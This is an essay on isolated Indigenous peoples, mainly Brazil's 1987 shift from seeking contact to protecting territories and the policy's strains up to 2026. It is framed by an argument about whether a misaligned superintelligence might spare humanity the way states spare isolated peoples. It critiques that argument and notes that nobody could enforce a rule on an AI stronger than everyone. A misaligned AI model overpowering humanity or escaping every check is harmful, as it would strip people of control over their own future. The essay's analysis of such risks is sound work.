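# Uncontacted peoples, nature reserves and the case for expecting powerful AI to leave humanity alone

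## Why these cases are compared with AI, and the terms needed

On 16 November 2026, about 20 Awá people from a group that has avoided outsiders for decades came out of the forest near a village and a government post in Maranhão, Brazil. They apparently asked for yams, and they carried the food back into the trees. According to La Nación's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns*, the Brazilian government put health workers in the area and repeated that its policy was not to encourage contact.

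Brazil has more than 200 million people, an army and a long record of taking Indigenous land. The Awá, armed with bows, could not stop the state from settling them in villages or clearing their forest. Yet under Brazil's no-contact policy, state agents do not seek contact with uncontacted groups and keep others away from them, except in emergencies. India similarly keeps outsiders off North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants shoot arrows at visitors. The United States has closed large tracts of wilderness to roads and logging, and the states that jointly govern Antarctica have banned mining there.

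Writers on AI risk are interested in this history because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, would have at least as great an advantage over all of humanity. If it were also misaligned, with goals different from those its makers intended, would the fact that powerful humans sometimes leave weaker people alone give any reason to expect it to leave humanity alone?

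### Isolated, uncontacted and recently contacted

An isolated people is an Indigenous group that avoids lasting relations with outsiders, usually while knowing that outsiders exist. "Uncontacted" is the more familiar English word, but it is slightly misleading because many of these groups have met outsiders and some still do from time to time. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a worldwide survey by Survival International, a London organisation that campaigns for Indigenous rights, uses a United Nations definition under which isolated groups do not maintain regular contact with the majority population and tend to shun outsiders. According to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*, FUNAI, Brazil's federal agency for Indigenous peoples, uses a similar test, the absence of permanent contact with the national population. Under either definition,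 a group that makes a single visit to outsiders still counts as isolated.

A recently contacted people has begun regular relations with outsiders and is still highly vulnerable to their diseases and pressures. The Zo'é of northern Pará are still called recently contacted, although they met missionaries in the 1980s. The term describes how a group deals with the rest of the world, regardless of when they first met, according to Superinteressante's earlier cover story *Os últimos povos isolados*.

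Most isolated groups know something of the societies around them. According to Survival International, most have metal tools that they got by trading with other Indigenous groups, took from settlements, or found abandoned or washed ashore. They can hear and see aircraft. Some raid nearby villages, shout warnings from a distance or leave crossed spears on a path. There is less evidence of what a group knows when outsiders have found only its footprints, gardens and empty shelters. In 1998 Brazil fully recognized the Massaco territory for a people no outsider had yet seen, and nobody could tell how much those people knew about Brazil.

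Many groups withdrew after violence. During the rubber boom of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, rubber barons enslaved and killed thousands of people in the western Amazon. Survival International thinks many of the isolated peoples there today are probably descended from those who escaped. In 1964, gunmen sent by local colonists killed at least 60 Juma people in the Brazilian Amazon, and the few survivors moved deeper into the forest. Loggers and ranchers attacked the Piripkura of Mato Grosso from the 1960s onward; Superinteressante counted three survivors, two of them still isolated. Officially, such peoples live in "voluntary" isolation. A family that stays hidden because gunmen shot its relatives has chosen isolation, but with few alternatives, and some specialists dislike the word "voluntary" because it can hide this history.

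The comparison with AI is complicated because the peoples whom states now leave alone are the remainder of a much larger number whom earlier settlers and governments did not leave alone.

### How many groups there are

Survival International counts at least 196 isolated peoples and groups in ten countries, listing West Papua separately from Indonesia, which governs it. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18, Bolivia 13, Venezuela and Indonesia four each, Ecuador three, India and West Papua two each, and Paraguay one. These figures add up to 199, but the published total is lower because some peoples live across borders and the researchers tried not to count them twice. In 2000 the organisation's estimate was "at least 70". It attributes the increase to better monitoring, easier communications and growing pressure on the forests, which forces more groups into view.

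For Brazil alone, FUNAI has logged 114 reports of isolated groups, which it calls records. In April 2025 Superinteressante reported that 29 of these were confirmed, 25 were under study and 60 were based on information FUNAI was still checking. The last category includes groups that people from nearby towns have glimpsed once or twice. A month earlier the state news agency, Agência Brasil (2025), had reported 28 as proven. The number for Brazil is therefore 29, 114 or 124, depending on how much evidence one requires. Survival International requires less evidence than FUNAI does to confirm a group, and accepts, among other things, well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources.

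Countries also count differently. Brazil lists each group separately, even where several probably belong to one people, so its isolated Yanomami count as eight groups. Peru counts the Mashco Piro as one people, although they live in separate groups over an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Survival International follows each country's convention and acknowledges that a uniform count of groups would exceed 196. The number of groups is also a poor guide to the number of people, since there are about 750 Mashco Piro and only two isolated Piripkura.

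Everyone who produces or disputes these numbers has some stake in them, because they affect claims to land. Of the 124 Brazilian groups, 36 live in places with no status or protection as Indigenous land. The French mining company Eramet, which works on the land of an isolated people in Indonesia, claimed in 2023 that such populations do not really exist, even in Amazonia. A campaigning organisation has the opposite incentive, but its count comes with a published method, which makes it easier to trust than its forecast that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he did not have enough information to endorse the forecast, though he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point.

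### Why contact kills

People resist a virus if they have caught it before or been vaccinated against it, and an isolated group has had neither protection. When influenza reaches a town, many people already have some resistance, so most adults stay well enough to look after the sick. In an isolated village almost nobody has any, so nearly everyone can fall ill within the same few days, leaving nobody to hunt, fetch water, keep the fires going or feed the infants. People then die of thirst and hunger during an illness they would have survived with ordinary nursing, and the nearest clinic may be days away by river.

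Alex Tinyú, a Nukak man from south-east Colombia, described something close to this to Survival International. He was a child when missionaries, coca growers, settlers and armed groups entered his people's territory in the late 1980s. Influenza killed whole families and left children with no parents or grandparents. Some of these children starved, some were taken by jaguars, and others fell into rivers. Hospitals were of limited help even to the Nukak who reached them, because patients refused the rice and onions or threw them up, and many died after they went home.

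Flight can make an outbreak worse. Bina Matis, who lived through the first contact of the Matis people in Brazil, recalled that his people caught illnesses at FUNAI's camp and rushed back into the forest, where they bathed in the river, sat by the fire and came down with pneumonia. Sick people who scatter may also infect relatives who never went near the outsiders. More epidemics usually follow the first, because the survivors are unprotected against each new disease. Measles and tuberculosis were still killing the Suruí Paiter of Brazil between 1980 and 1986, some years after their first contact. Peruvian government research cited by Survival International found that Indigenous populations need an average of 150 years to stabilise after contact. Estimates of the death toll vary and rest on patchy records.

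It can be hard to establish who caused a particular outbreak. Superinteressante reported that a quarter of the Zo'é died of ordinary diseases such as influenza after evangelical missionaries of the Missão Novas Tribos approached them between 1982 and 1987. In a reply that the magazine printed, the mission cited a federal police inquiry that had not found enough evidence to link its presence to the deaths, pointed out that nut gatherers and hunters had also met the Zo'é, and complained that the death count rested on the Zo'é's own recollections. These are fair points about one case, but they don't change the general vulnerability. In an official note quoted in JC's *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta* (2026), the Brazilian government gave the same reason for alarm over the Awá, who have had limited past exposure to infectious agents.

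People can cause these harms without ill will. The FUNAI team that hung knives and pans along a trail as gifts for the Matis could carry the same viruses as loggers. A powerful society that wants an isolated people to survive therefore has to restrain its well-meaning citizens as well as its greedy ones.

### The international norm

In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises their rights to self-determination and to the lands they have traditionally held. It also calls on states to seek their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect those lands. Governments cannot ask for consent from peoples whom nobody may approach. The UN human rights office addressed this problem in its 2012 guidelines for the Amazon, the Gran Chaco and eastern Paraguay. Under the guidelines, governments should treat these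 peoples' avoidance of outsiders as an exercise of self-determination, refrain from seeking contact and protect their land.

Survival International draws the strictest conclusion. It argues that asking for consent would already be contact, so consent is impossible, and international law therefore prohibits any outside activity on an isolated people's land. This seems to go further than the two UN texts alone can support. A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and guidelines are weaker still. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty on Indigenous peoples, does bind the countries that have ratified it, but it relies on them to carry it out.

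In practice, the norm's force depends on each government. Survival International finds that national law is generally stronger in South America than in Asia and the Pacific, but that implementation is often weak even where the law is good. Brazil's stated position follows the guidelines closely. In the note that JC quotes, the government said it aimed to secure the conditions for these peoples to remain isolated if they so decide. UN bodies can visit and advise, but they have no rangers to send. CTI (2026), a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous peoples, reported that UN human rights experts spent the first ten days of June 2026 in Brazil and promised recommendations on isolated and recently contacted peoples, including on land protection and cooperation in border regions.

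### The argument from precedent

Stripped down, the argument that connects all this to AI has three steps.

1. Powerful societies sometimes leave weaker peoples and wild places alone, although they could take what is there.
2. A superintelligence would stand to humanity roughly as those societies stand to isolated peoples and wild places.
3. So there is some reason to expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone, even if it did not share human goals.

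The first step is true, but the argument depends heavily on the word "sometimes". Anyone could start from the rubber boom and use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The second step is an analogy, and the officials who decided to leave the Awá alone were humans dealing with other humans, whereas an AI would not be human. "Some reason" could mean only that the strong are capable of holding back, which a single good case would show. It could also mean that they probably will, and supporting that claim requires knowing how often restraint happens and under what conditions.

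Four questions help to sort the cases. One is how much a government gave up by holding back. Leaving alone a forest that nobody yet wants is weak evidence of restraint, while giving up timber, gold or oil is stronger evidence. The loss can be large. In Brazil, 88 of the country's isolated groups and their Indigenous neighbours live on 75 million hectares of land with some degree of recognition, an area bigger than Texas. It is a separate question whether anyone in government felt that loss when making the decision.

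The cases also differ in why the powerful side chose restraint. It may close a border out of guilt over past deaths, respect for a people's wishes, love of a landscape or fear of arrows, and not all of these motives carry over to a machine. A case that rests on fellow-feeling supports the third step only if the AI would have something like it, while a case that rests on the effort or risk of conquest supports it only if conquering humanity would take the AI much effort or put it at risk.

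It matters who enforced the rule, because the people who decide to hold back are rarely the people who want the land. In Maranhão the Guajajara, neighbours of the Awá, run their own patrols against loggers, and elsewhere courts, field agents, journalists and foreign campaigners have helped enforce the rule. If a superintelligence were stronger than everyone else combined, there might be nobody who could hold it to a rule.

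The last question is what made the protection fail. Some protections failed when a road arrived, others when a new government took office or the price of a metal rose. An isolated people needs protection every year, because one visitor with influenza can be enough to undo decades of it.

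## Brazil's 1987 decision to stop seeking contact

For most of the twentieth century the Brazilian government sent expeditions into the forest to find isolated peoples, win them over with presents and bring them into national society. Many of the men who led these expeditions believed they were saving lives, and some of them later persuaded the government to adopt its current policy of not seeking contact.

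### Contact as a form of protection

In 1910 the Brazilian government founded the Indian Protection Service (SPI) under an army officer named Cândido Rondon. He was remarkably gentle by the standards of the rubber boom, and his rule for hostile encounters with Indigenous people was "die if necessary, never kill." Sydney Possuelo, the field agent who later did most to change the policy, told Mongabay in 2023 that an arrow once struck Rondon's bandolier as he rode near a Nambikwara village. His officers wanted to fight back, but Rondon refused because he thought that he and his men were the invaders.

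The rule restrained the SPI's agents once they met a people, but they were still required to make contact. They called their method attraction and pacification. A team known as an attraction front camped near an isolated people, left out metal tools and other gifts, and waited for them to come closer, which could take years. The aim was integration. In *Q&A With Iconoclast Who Makes First Contact With Amazonian Tribes* (2007), Possuelo told the science writer Claudio Angelo that this policy rested on the belief that civilization belonged to all mankind, so somebody ought to bring it to those who did not yet have it.

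Contact was deadly from the start. An SPI official reported that influenza had killed more than half of the Kaingang of São Paulo who were alive at the beginning of 1912. When his colleagues went to help one Kaingang group, they found only bones. In 1954 measles infected 654 people in what later became the Xingu Indigenous Park, and 114 of them died despite medical care. Both accounts come from *Better alone than in bad company*, an essay by health workers who have taken part in first contacts. They think the SPI's policy helped some peoples survive. But the state had evidence that peaceful contact could destroy a people more than seventy years before it stopped seeking contact.

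The SPI also got worse after Rondon left. According to Possuelo, owners of rubber forests would complain that Indigenous people were "bothering" them and ask the agency to remove these people. He says that local interests paid for many of the expeditions and that the agency ended up selling Indigenous land with the inhabitants still on it. The government abolished the SPI in 1967 after accusations of corruption, violence and genocide, and replaced it with FUNAI. Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* notes that FUNAI had a less colonial outlook but kept looking for isolated peoples.

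### Clearing the way for roads

In the 1970s Brazil's military government began cutting highways through the Amazon, which it regarded as empty. When people turned out to be living there, it called in sertanistas, field agents who specialised in finding and contacting isolated peoples. One of them, Possuelo, recalls in his essay *Uncontacted tribes* that he led expeditions to "pacify" groups in the path of the roads, and that he believed at the time he was inviting them to share a more advanced world. But contact had become a stage in road building. Once a people had accepted a government camp, the state could move them or build through their land.

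The Panará lived in the path of the BR-163, the road from Cuiabá to Santarém. A FUNAI attraction front began approaching them in 1967 and made official contact in 1973. Survivors remember people starting to cough and run fevers while still fleeing from the team, and then dying quickly. *Isolated groups*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Indigenous Peoples in Brazil, reports 87 survivors out of 400, which implies a death rate of 78 per cent. The health workers' essay gives a rate of 82.4 per cent from illness and violence. The government moved the survivors to the Xingu park.

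Blood tests provide some evidence of when influenza reached the Panará. People who have caught a strain usually carry antibodies against it afterwards, so their antibodies can roughly date an infection. In 1980 researchers tested Panará adults who had lived through the contact. None had antibodies against strains that circulated before 1967, when the attraction front began work. Only 5 per cent had them for strains that circulated up to 1973, and 55 per cent for strains up to 1980. The samples came only from survivors, so they cannot show how many of the dead had caught influenza before 1973. But the results fit the Panará's own account, in which the disease came with the outsiders.

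Other road projects had similar results. The Waimiri Atroari fell from around 3,000 people to about 500 after the government forced contact on them to build the BR-174.

The Arara, who lived near Altamira in Pará, were better known for fighting back. The Trans-Amazonian Highway had brought settlers into the area, and the Arara attacked the road crews. In December 1979, after a FUNAI front had spent nine years trying to approach them, they seriously wounded several of its workers with arrows. FUNAI sent for Possuelo, whose preparations were about as careful as those of any contact expedition. He spent a week flying over the area and then asked for a medical team, a helicopter and the removal of the invaders, because he expected disease to be the main danger.

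After nine months some Arara came to the camp and went to see the city, as they wanted. When they returned, some stayed with the FUNAI team and others walked back to their longhouse in the forest. Soon a few of those at the camp began coughing, and the doctors gave them antibiotics, but the people in the forest had no doctors. Possuelo sent out search parties, which found several bodies. One was a woman whose daughter, five or six years old, was on top of her, trying to nurse. During an influenza epidemic in 1981, Wellington Gomes Figueiredo, another sertanista, walked to an Arara village and found nearly everyone lying weak in their hammocks, with one woman and a boy of about seven feeding all the others.

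Possuelo gave no total for the Arara dead. Brazil has never kept systematic records of deaths after contact, so most of the before-and-after numbers come from scattered sources. One such figure is that a quarter of the Zo'é died, and the mission involved disputes its part in the deaths. It seems clear that the missionaries themselves asked FUNAI for help when people began dying, as Superinteressante reported. FUNAI expelled them in 1991 and set up its own health care and surveillance in the territory. Two years after contact, a survey of 34 Zo'é adults found that all had antibodies against malaria but none had any against measles, chickenpox or rubella, so epidemics of those three diseases were still possible.

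The state had not arranged this contact, so a rule that bound only FUNAI's own agents would have done nothing for the Zo'é.

### The meeting of June 1987

Two organisations that worked with Indigenous peoples, the Indigenist Missionary Council and Operation Anchieta, objected before the sertanistas did. In October 1986, soon after the end of military rule, they held a meeting on isolated and recently contacted groups. The 23 participants included Indigenous representatives, anthropologists, lawyers and people from FUNAI. They mapped the known isolated groups and issued a statement attacking a FUNAI plan to attract the last of them. They suspected that the plan's real purpose was to make room for the government's next development projects.

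Eight months later FUNAI sponsored the first national meeting of sertanistas in Brasília, which Possuelo organised. The sertanistas had spent their careers making contact, and they argued from what had happened afterwards. Possuelo had taken part in contacts with seven peoples. Each time, he said, people who had faced his teams with bows and arrows were thin and begging by the roadside a year later. They depended on the state for food, and their children no longer learned what their parents knew. In some groups between 50 and 90 per cent had died, according to Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015).

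Possuelo remembers a colleague complaining that the change would take away the glory of a sertanista's job, which lay in discovering peoples and revealing them to the world. Possuelo answered that the glory should be in "defending a people he will never see."

The meeting agreed that contact was harmful in itself. Its final document called on FUNAI to map all the isolated groups in Brazil at once, close their territories to outsiders and keep watch around the edges. It still allowed agents to make contact when a group was evidently "no longer able to withstand the farms surrounding and invading its territory". The sertanistas regarded contact as essential to protecting the group then, and health care was to come first.

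Later accounts differ on the exception. According to the encyclopedia entry, FUNAI contacted groups only if they were "at risk", while the Pulitzer Center story says it did so only if they faced extinction. The difference matters because almost every isolated people in Brazil is at risk from something. The document itself sets a standard between the two, allowing contact only when FUNAI judges that a group can no longer hold out.

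Within about a year the recommendations had become FUNAI policy. The agency created a unit for isolated peoples, which Possuelo ran, with a few interruptions, until 2006. Ethno-environmental protection fronts replaced the attraction fronts. The new teams had many of the same skills and worked in the same forests, but their job was to watch for loggers, miners and settlers and keep them away from the isolated people. There were six fronts at first and later twelve.

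The law changed at almost the same time. Article 231 of Brazil's 1988 Constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' original rights to the lands they traditionally occupy, and requires the federal government to demarcate and protect those lands. "Original" means that the right comes from occupying the land and exists before any official grants it. This suits isolated peoples especially well, since they cannot apply for land rights. The government still has to draw the boundaries, though. Possuelo, who was president of FUNAI for a time in the early 1990s, told Mongabay that "when the government wants to act, it does." He says the country doubled the area of its Indigenous territories in his first year in the job.

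### Guilt, respect and money

Most of what is known about why the Brazilian state accepted this policy comes from Possuelo, who has told the story many times and is usually at the centre of it. His accounts differ slightly. He presented the Arara expedition to Mongabay as the turning point, but told Angelo that there was no single moment and that he had argued for a decade before anyone listened. Both could be true, but he was explaining his life's work thirty years later, which makes him a less than ideal source on other people's motives.

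Guilt clearly motivated the sertanistas, who had led the expeditions and seen the bodies. But guilt alone might have led only to better medical teams, which was roughly what Possuelo had tried with the Arara. He had doctors, a helicopter and antibiotics, but people still died because they walked home before anyone knew they were infected. He concluded that more care would not be enough.

Respect for the peoples' wishes is a different motive, and would apply even if nobody fell ill. In his essay, Possuelo writes that the first right of isolated peoples is to remain isolated. He remembers finding sharpened bamboo stakes hidden under leaves on a forest trail in 1971, which he took as a sign that people were determined to keep outsiders away. But the 1987 test for contact was whether a group could still hold out against invaders, which concerns its survival rather than its wishes. The emphasis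 on choice seems to have grown later. It also requires guessing what isolated people want. Asked how they would feel about his policy, Possuelo said that in their place he would not want white people around, but some of the Arara, once they had come to the camp, had asked to see the city.

Possuelo also gave a financial reason, telling Angelo that demarcating land cost the government much less than making contact for its own sake. Scientific American's *Prime Directive for the Last Americans* (2007) reports that he won officials over by arguing that guarding a boundary was more practical than providing for a contacted people indefinitely, and that the state would no longer face charges of genocide. These arguments could persuade an official who did not care much about isolated peoples either way, and they may have been decisive.

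The comparison understates the policy's cost because it covered only government spending and left out the value of the timber, minerals and farmland that nobody would now exploit. The peoples in the way of the great highways had already lost their land by 1987, which made it easier to be generous to those who were left. But the 1986 protesters thought the government had plans for some of the remaining land too, so restraint still meant giving something up. Much of the cost came later, since each territory had to be closed and demarcated separately. Twenty years after the meeting, Brazil had demarcated fewer than a dozen lands with isolated peoples.

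At the time of the Scientific American profile, critics called the policy a burden on taxpayers that only delayed integration. Márcio Santilli, a former president of FUNAI, partly agreed. He said the policy does delay integration, but that the extra time softens the effects of contact. A group of scientists has since argued for controlled contact instead, in which outsiders plan and start the meeting with medical care in place.

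### Protecting people without meeting them

FUNAI has to know where an isolated people lives to keep outsiders away, and it has to learn this without getting close. Daniel Cangussu, who coordinates the protection front for the Madeira and Purus rivers, calls the work an archaeology of the present. It can be slow, and his front has followed one group, at Mamoriá Grande in the south of Amazonas state, since 2021.

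A case usually starts when a hunter or an Indigenous neighbour reports finding a strange path or an empty shelter. FUNAI staff then interview local people, read historical accounts of the region, compare the languages and crafts of nearby peoples, and check for roads, dams and smuggling routes. At Mamoriá Grande, residents had already come across traces of people who seemed to return to the area in cycles.

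Low flights help where people live in villages. From the air, staff can count houses and gardens and compare them with those of known peoples. In some places they can also see hairstyles and body paint. Flights are expensive, so researchers also use satellite images. In 2014 the anthropologist Robert Walker and his colleagues used such images to find at least five villages of isolated people near the Peruvian border and measure their cleared areas. The method is less useful for hunter-gatherers who sleep in leaf shelters under the trees.

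For them, FUNAI has to send people in on foot. Superinteressante's *Arqueologia do presente* describes the precautions. Everyone on the team must have up-to-date tests for contagious diseases. They avoid places where the group is likely to be at that season, and they turn back immediately if they hear voices. They leave every object where they found it, so the owners can tell that someone came and took nothing.

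These precautions can fail. An Internazionale reporter joined an expedition to Mamoriá Grande for a story published in 2026, which describes how FUNAI confirmed the group's existence in August 2021. A team had pitched camp without realising that the isolated people were close by. When the people noticed them and started shouting and moving about, the FUNAI agents fled. They came back later to study the site.

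The expedition in the 2026 story was more typical. In summer the team visited a camp that the group uses in winter. José Lopes Apurinã, an Indigenous guide, followed saplings bent at waist height to mark the edges of a path, and a thicker broken branch that marked a junction. Bark was missing from shrubs whose fibre makes good rope. At the abandoned camp the team checked the tree trunks for marks left by hammock cords. Large hammocks are for adults and small ones for children, and each family keeps its own fire, so a careful observer can estimate how many people stayed there and how many were children.

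The team that located the group in 2021 estimated that it had about 25 people, based on hammock supports and the remains of fires, according to ContilNet Notícias' *Funai cria nova área de proteção a indígenas isolados* (2024). They had been living in four shelters about 300 metres apart beside a stream. Survival International's *Brazil* (2024) reports several dozen people and lists pottery, woven baskets and bows among the finds. The estimate is rough, and FUNAI generally prefers not to publish such numbers in case they help an attacker.

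Over several years, the traces can show much more than the number of people. A stronger post for a hammock may mean a woman is pregnant, and a tiny hammock beside it some months later means the baby was born. The print of a walking stick suggests someone old. Cangussu has never met the Hi-Merimã, another isolated people nearby, but he has followed them for so long that children whose traces he read in 2010 are now adults.

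The evidence then goes to FUNAI's headquarters, which decides whether to treat the group as confirmed or leave it under study. The protection of the group's land depends on this decision. In 2021 the agency's leaders, appointed under President Jair Bolsonaro, refused to recognise the Mamoriá Grande group, holding that the people were Hi-Merimã who had wandered outside their usual area. Aparicio, Girardi and colleagues (2026), in *Povos indígenas isolados ante as políticas da extrema direita brasileira no governo*, describe shelving such files as one of several techniques FUNAI used in those years to deny rights. The group's identity is still uncertain. Pulitzer Center's *Expedition To Monitor the Isolated Indigenous People of Mamoriá Grande* (2026) mentions a suspicion that they are a branch of the Hi-Merimã, though that would hardly have justified leaving their camps unprotected.

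Confirmation is supposed to lead quickly to a land-use restriction, a temporary order that closes the area to everyone without FUNAI's permission. The order for Mamoriá Grande took more than three years. FUNAI signed it in December 2024, almost two years after Bolsonaro left office. It covers nearly 260,000 hectares, more than twice the size of the city of Rio de Janeiro. Before the order, FUNAI's agents had no firm legal basis for inspections there, according to Em Tempo's *Indígena de tribo isolada faz contato com ribeirinhos em comunidade no Amazonas*.

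The order gives the government time for demarcation, which permanently fixes the boundary in law. A technical group has to study the land and propose its limits before the government can approve them. Terras Indígenas no Brasil's *Terra Indígena Mamoriá Grande e Igarapé Grande* lists the first order of this identification stage in July 2024, whereas Aparicio and colleagues date the start of identification to 2025. Demarcation can take decades, during which anyone with an interest in the land can lobby against it.

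Some opponents of the restriction at Mamoriá Grande are poor. About a fifth of the proposed area overlaps with a reserve where around 1,500 riverside families live by tapping rubber, gathering nuts and fishing. A former president of their association complained to Mongabay, in *Isolated tribes at one of the last frontiers of Brazil's Amazon* (2025), that his neighbours could no longer enter the forest to do this work. Two senators introduced a bill to suspend the restriction order, citing its economic effects on local communities. FUNAI has met with residents to look for a compromise. The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because the people harmed by the restriction often had no part in deciding on it.

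Guard posts help enforce the boundary. FUNAI has two at Mamoriá Grande, according to Correio Braziliense's *Indígena isolado tenta contato voluntário no Amazonas* (2025). Staff there watch the rivers for hunters and fishers, and can respond if the isolated people come out.

On 12 February 2025, a hungry young man carrying two unlit torches walked up to a riverside house about five kilometres from one of the posts. His fire had gone out in the rainy season, when dry wood is almost impossible to find, and he was asking for a light. Fishermen lit the torches with a cigarette lighter, and he ran back to a woman and a baby waiting in the trees. The residents called FUNAI, which activated a contingency plan and sent health workers.

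Brazil was slow to prepare for the medical risks of contact. In June 2014 young men from an isolated group known as the Xinane approached a village in Acre, and within days some of them were coughing. By the time the first doctor arrived, about a week after they fell ill, they had gone back into the forest. He found them, treated them and persuaded them to stay away from home until they recovered. He later noted that the virus was probably mild and that influenza might have killed many. Even in 2015, neither FUNAI nor the health ministry had an official plan for such outbreaks. In 2018 the government issued joint rules on health care for isolated and recently contacted peoples.

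The Mamoriá Grande family camped near the FUNAI agents, who fished and hunted for them while a health team treated them for apparent anaemia. Speakers of the region's languages came to help but could not understand the family, so both sides used gestures. By the time of the 2026 story, the family was living alone again and FUNAI was following them at a distance.

### The Korubo and the exception

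In 1996 Possuelo himself sought contact with the Korubo, who live in the Vale do Javari, an Indigenous territory in the far west of Brazil. The territory covers more than 8 million hectares, roughly the size of Austria, and has more reports of isolated groups than any other. Gazeta's *Funai inicia expedição em área de indígenas isolados no Amazonas* counts ten confirmed groups there, and Superinteressante's *Sobrevivência de povos isolados na Amazônia depende de novas estratégias* gives a more recent count of at least 14.

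Outsiders first met the Korubo in 1972, but no lasting relations followed. Over the next two decades the Korubo clubbed to death many people who entered their land. Possuelo approached one clan with gifts, and his team sang as they walked, because enemies approach silently. The meetings were peaceful. He then kept anthropologists away from the clan, for the anthropologists' safety, and left a larger Korubo group alone because it lived so deep in the forest that it was unlikely to meet outsiders.

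Possuelo's contact with the Korubo stretched the wording of the 1987 exception he had helped to write. It was reasonable to argue that continual fighting with loggers and other intruders would probably kill more people than a careful meeting. But the Korubo had not obviously lost the ability to hold out, since they were killing many of the people who came. Possuelo seems to have used the exception to prevent a disaster he expected, instead of waiting until the group was close to collapse. He also headed the unit that applied the rule, so he had a large part in deciding whether the contact he wanted was allowed.

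The policy held, although an exception this flexible could easily have undone it. FUNAI made contact with five isolated groups between 1987 and 2013, about one every five years. The Korubo did far better after contact than the Panará. Across the contacts of 1996, 2014 and 2015, 60 Korubo settled in villages near where the Ituí and Itaquaí rivers meet, and a later Pulitzer Center report puts the settlement's population at 127. Some of the increase may be relatives who joined afterwards, and the report mentions new diseases as well as greater safety from outsiders.

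FUNAI later sent another expedition to the Korubo, with health workers and police and army support. The agency hoped to reunite about 21 recently contacted Korubo with 31 who were still isolated, and to prevent a dispute over territory between the Korubo and their neighbours, the Matis. Both peoples had been asking FUNAI to come.

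## Brazil's policy under pressure, 1988 to 2026

Bruno Pereira led that last Korubo expedition in 2019, as head of FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples. He lost the post within months, and in 2022 gunmen killed him on a river near the Javari territory. The no-contact policy stayed in force throughout, and no government since 1987 has returned to seeking contact as a general aim. But the money, policing and legal work devoted to keeping everyone else out rose and fell.

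### Unfinished boundaries and temporary orders

The 1988 Constitution gave the federal government five years to demarcate all Indigenous lands, and the government missed the deadline. In January 1996 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso signed Decree 1775, which allows states, municipalities and anyone else with an interest to challenge a proposed Indigenous land. They can do so from the start of the study until 90 days after FUNAI publishes its report. FUNAI then has 60 days to respond, and the justice minister has 30 days to accept the boundary, ask for more work or reject it.

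The government argued, reasonably, that courts might otherwise annul demarcations because landholders had never had a hearing. But isolated peoples can't hire lawyers as ranchers can, so they depend on FUNAI to argue their side. The decree also gives them an important protection. One article lets FUNAI control entry to areas where it has found isolated peoples, and FUNAI bases its land-use restrictions on that article.

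On paper these steps take months, but they have taken far longer for the Kawahiva of the Rio Pardo, in Mato Grosso. FUNAI confirmed the group's existence in 1999. The justice minister declared about 412,000 hectares to be their land in 2016, but the boundary still had to be physically marked and the president still had to give final approval. Survival International complained that the land remained unprotected 25 years after FUNAI confirmed the group's existence.

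Until a demarcation is finished, the group may depend on a restriction order with an expiry date. This gives land grabbers a reason to wait, because they may profit if the order lapses. A typical land grabber clears some forest, puts cattle on it, enters the plot in a government land register that relies on the claimant's own declarations, and then lobbies for a title.

FUNAI first restricted the Piripkura land, about 242,000 hectares in Mato Grosso, in 2008. In September 2021 it renewed the order for only six months, instead of the previous three years. Indigenous and environmental organisations calculated from satellite data that intruders had cleared about 2,400 hectares there in the twelve months to July 2021, while the three-year order was still in force. That order clearly hadn't kept intruders out, but renewing it for only six months gave them even more reason to hope the protection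 would lapse.

At Ituna-Itatá in Pará, FUNAI let the protection order expire in January 2022 and renewed it only after a federal court intervened. Land grabbers had already registered claims to almost the whole area, and in 2019 it had been the most deforested Indigenous land in the country. FUNAI had evidence of an isolated group there but had not confirmed it, so politicians allied with the ranchers could argue that the order protected nobody. They might have been right, but if the group existed, lifting the order could have killed its members, while keeping it would only have delayed some ranching.

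Fábio Ribeiro, who runs the Observatory of Isolated Indigenous Peoples (Opi), a Brazilian monitoring organisation, thinks the state's rules of evidence are backwards. He told Gonçalves (2025), in *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*, that FUNAI practically needs a photograph with isolated people to protect their land, while a developer needs only a statement that nobody is there. He exaggerates, since FUNAI accepts huts, gardens and footprints as evidence. But about three-quarters of its records were still unconfirmed in December 2025, and its coordinator for isolated peoples, Marco Aurélio Milken Tosta, admitted that the agency could not work on all of them.

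There is good evidence that completing a demarcation reduces deforestation. *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi, 2020) used satellite data for 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories. Land on either side of a border usually has similar soil and access to roads, so a sharp difference in deforestation probably comes from the border itself. The study also compared territories before and after final presidential approval, which grants full property rights. Deforestation fell significantly inside territories with these rights, but the study found no such effect in territories without them. The study covers Indigenous lands in general. Isolated peoples cannot patrol a border or call the police, so legal title may protect them less unless somebody else enforces it.

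### Too few guards

In December 2025 each of FUNAI's 12 protection fronts had, on average, about ten records of isolated groups to cover. Tosta said the main difficulty was finding trained people as well as money, because the work requires people who can read the traces of an isolated group and cope with long expeditions on foot. FUNAI offered 502 jobs in 2024 and was hiring 1,000 temporary workers a year later, most of them Indigenous, but new recruits can't immediately replace people with twenty years' experience in the forest.

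Budget cuts made the shortage worse. In 2017 FUNAI closed several of its bases for monitoring isolated peoples. That August, gold miners in a bar near the Javari Valley reportedly boasted of having killed about ten isolated people. Prosecutors investigated but never established that a massacre had happened. Deaths among isolated peoples are hard to count because state agents must not approach them, and harder still to count when the nearest base has closed.

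Gold miners were also invading the Yanomami territory in the far north, where several isolated groups live among a much larger contacted population. According to monitoring by Hutukara, a Yanomami association, the area damaged by illegal mining roughly quadrupled between October 2018 and December 2022, to about 5,000 hectares. This is a small part of a territory larger than Portugal, but the harm spreads further because miners bring malaria and mercury, frighten off game and travel far beyond their pits.

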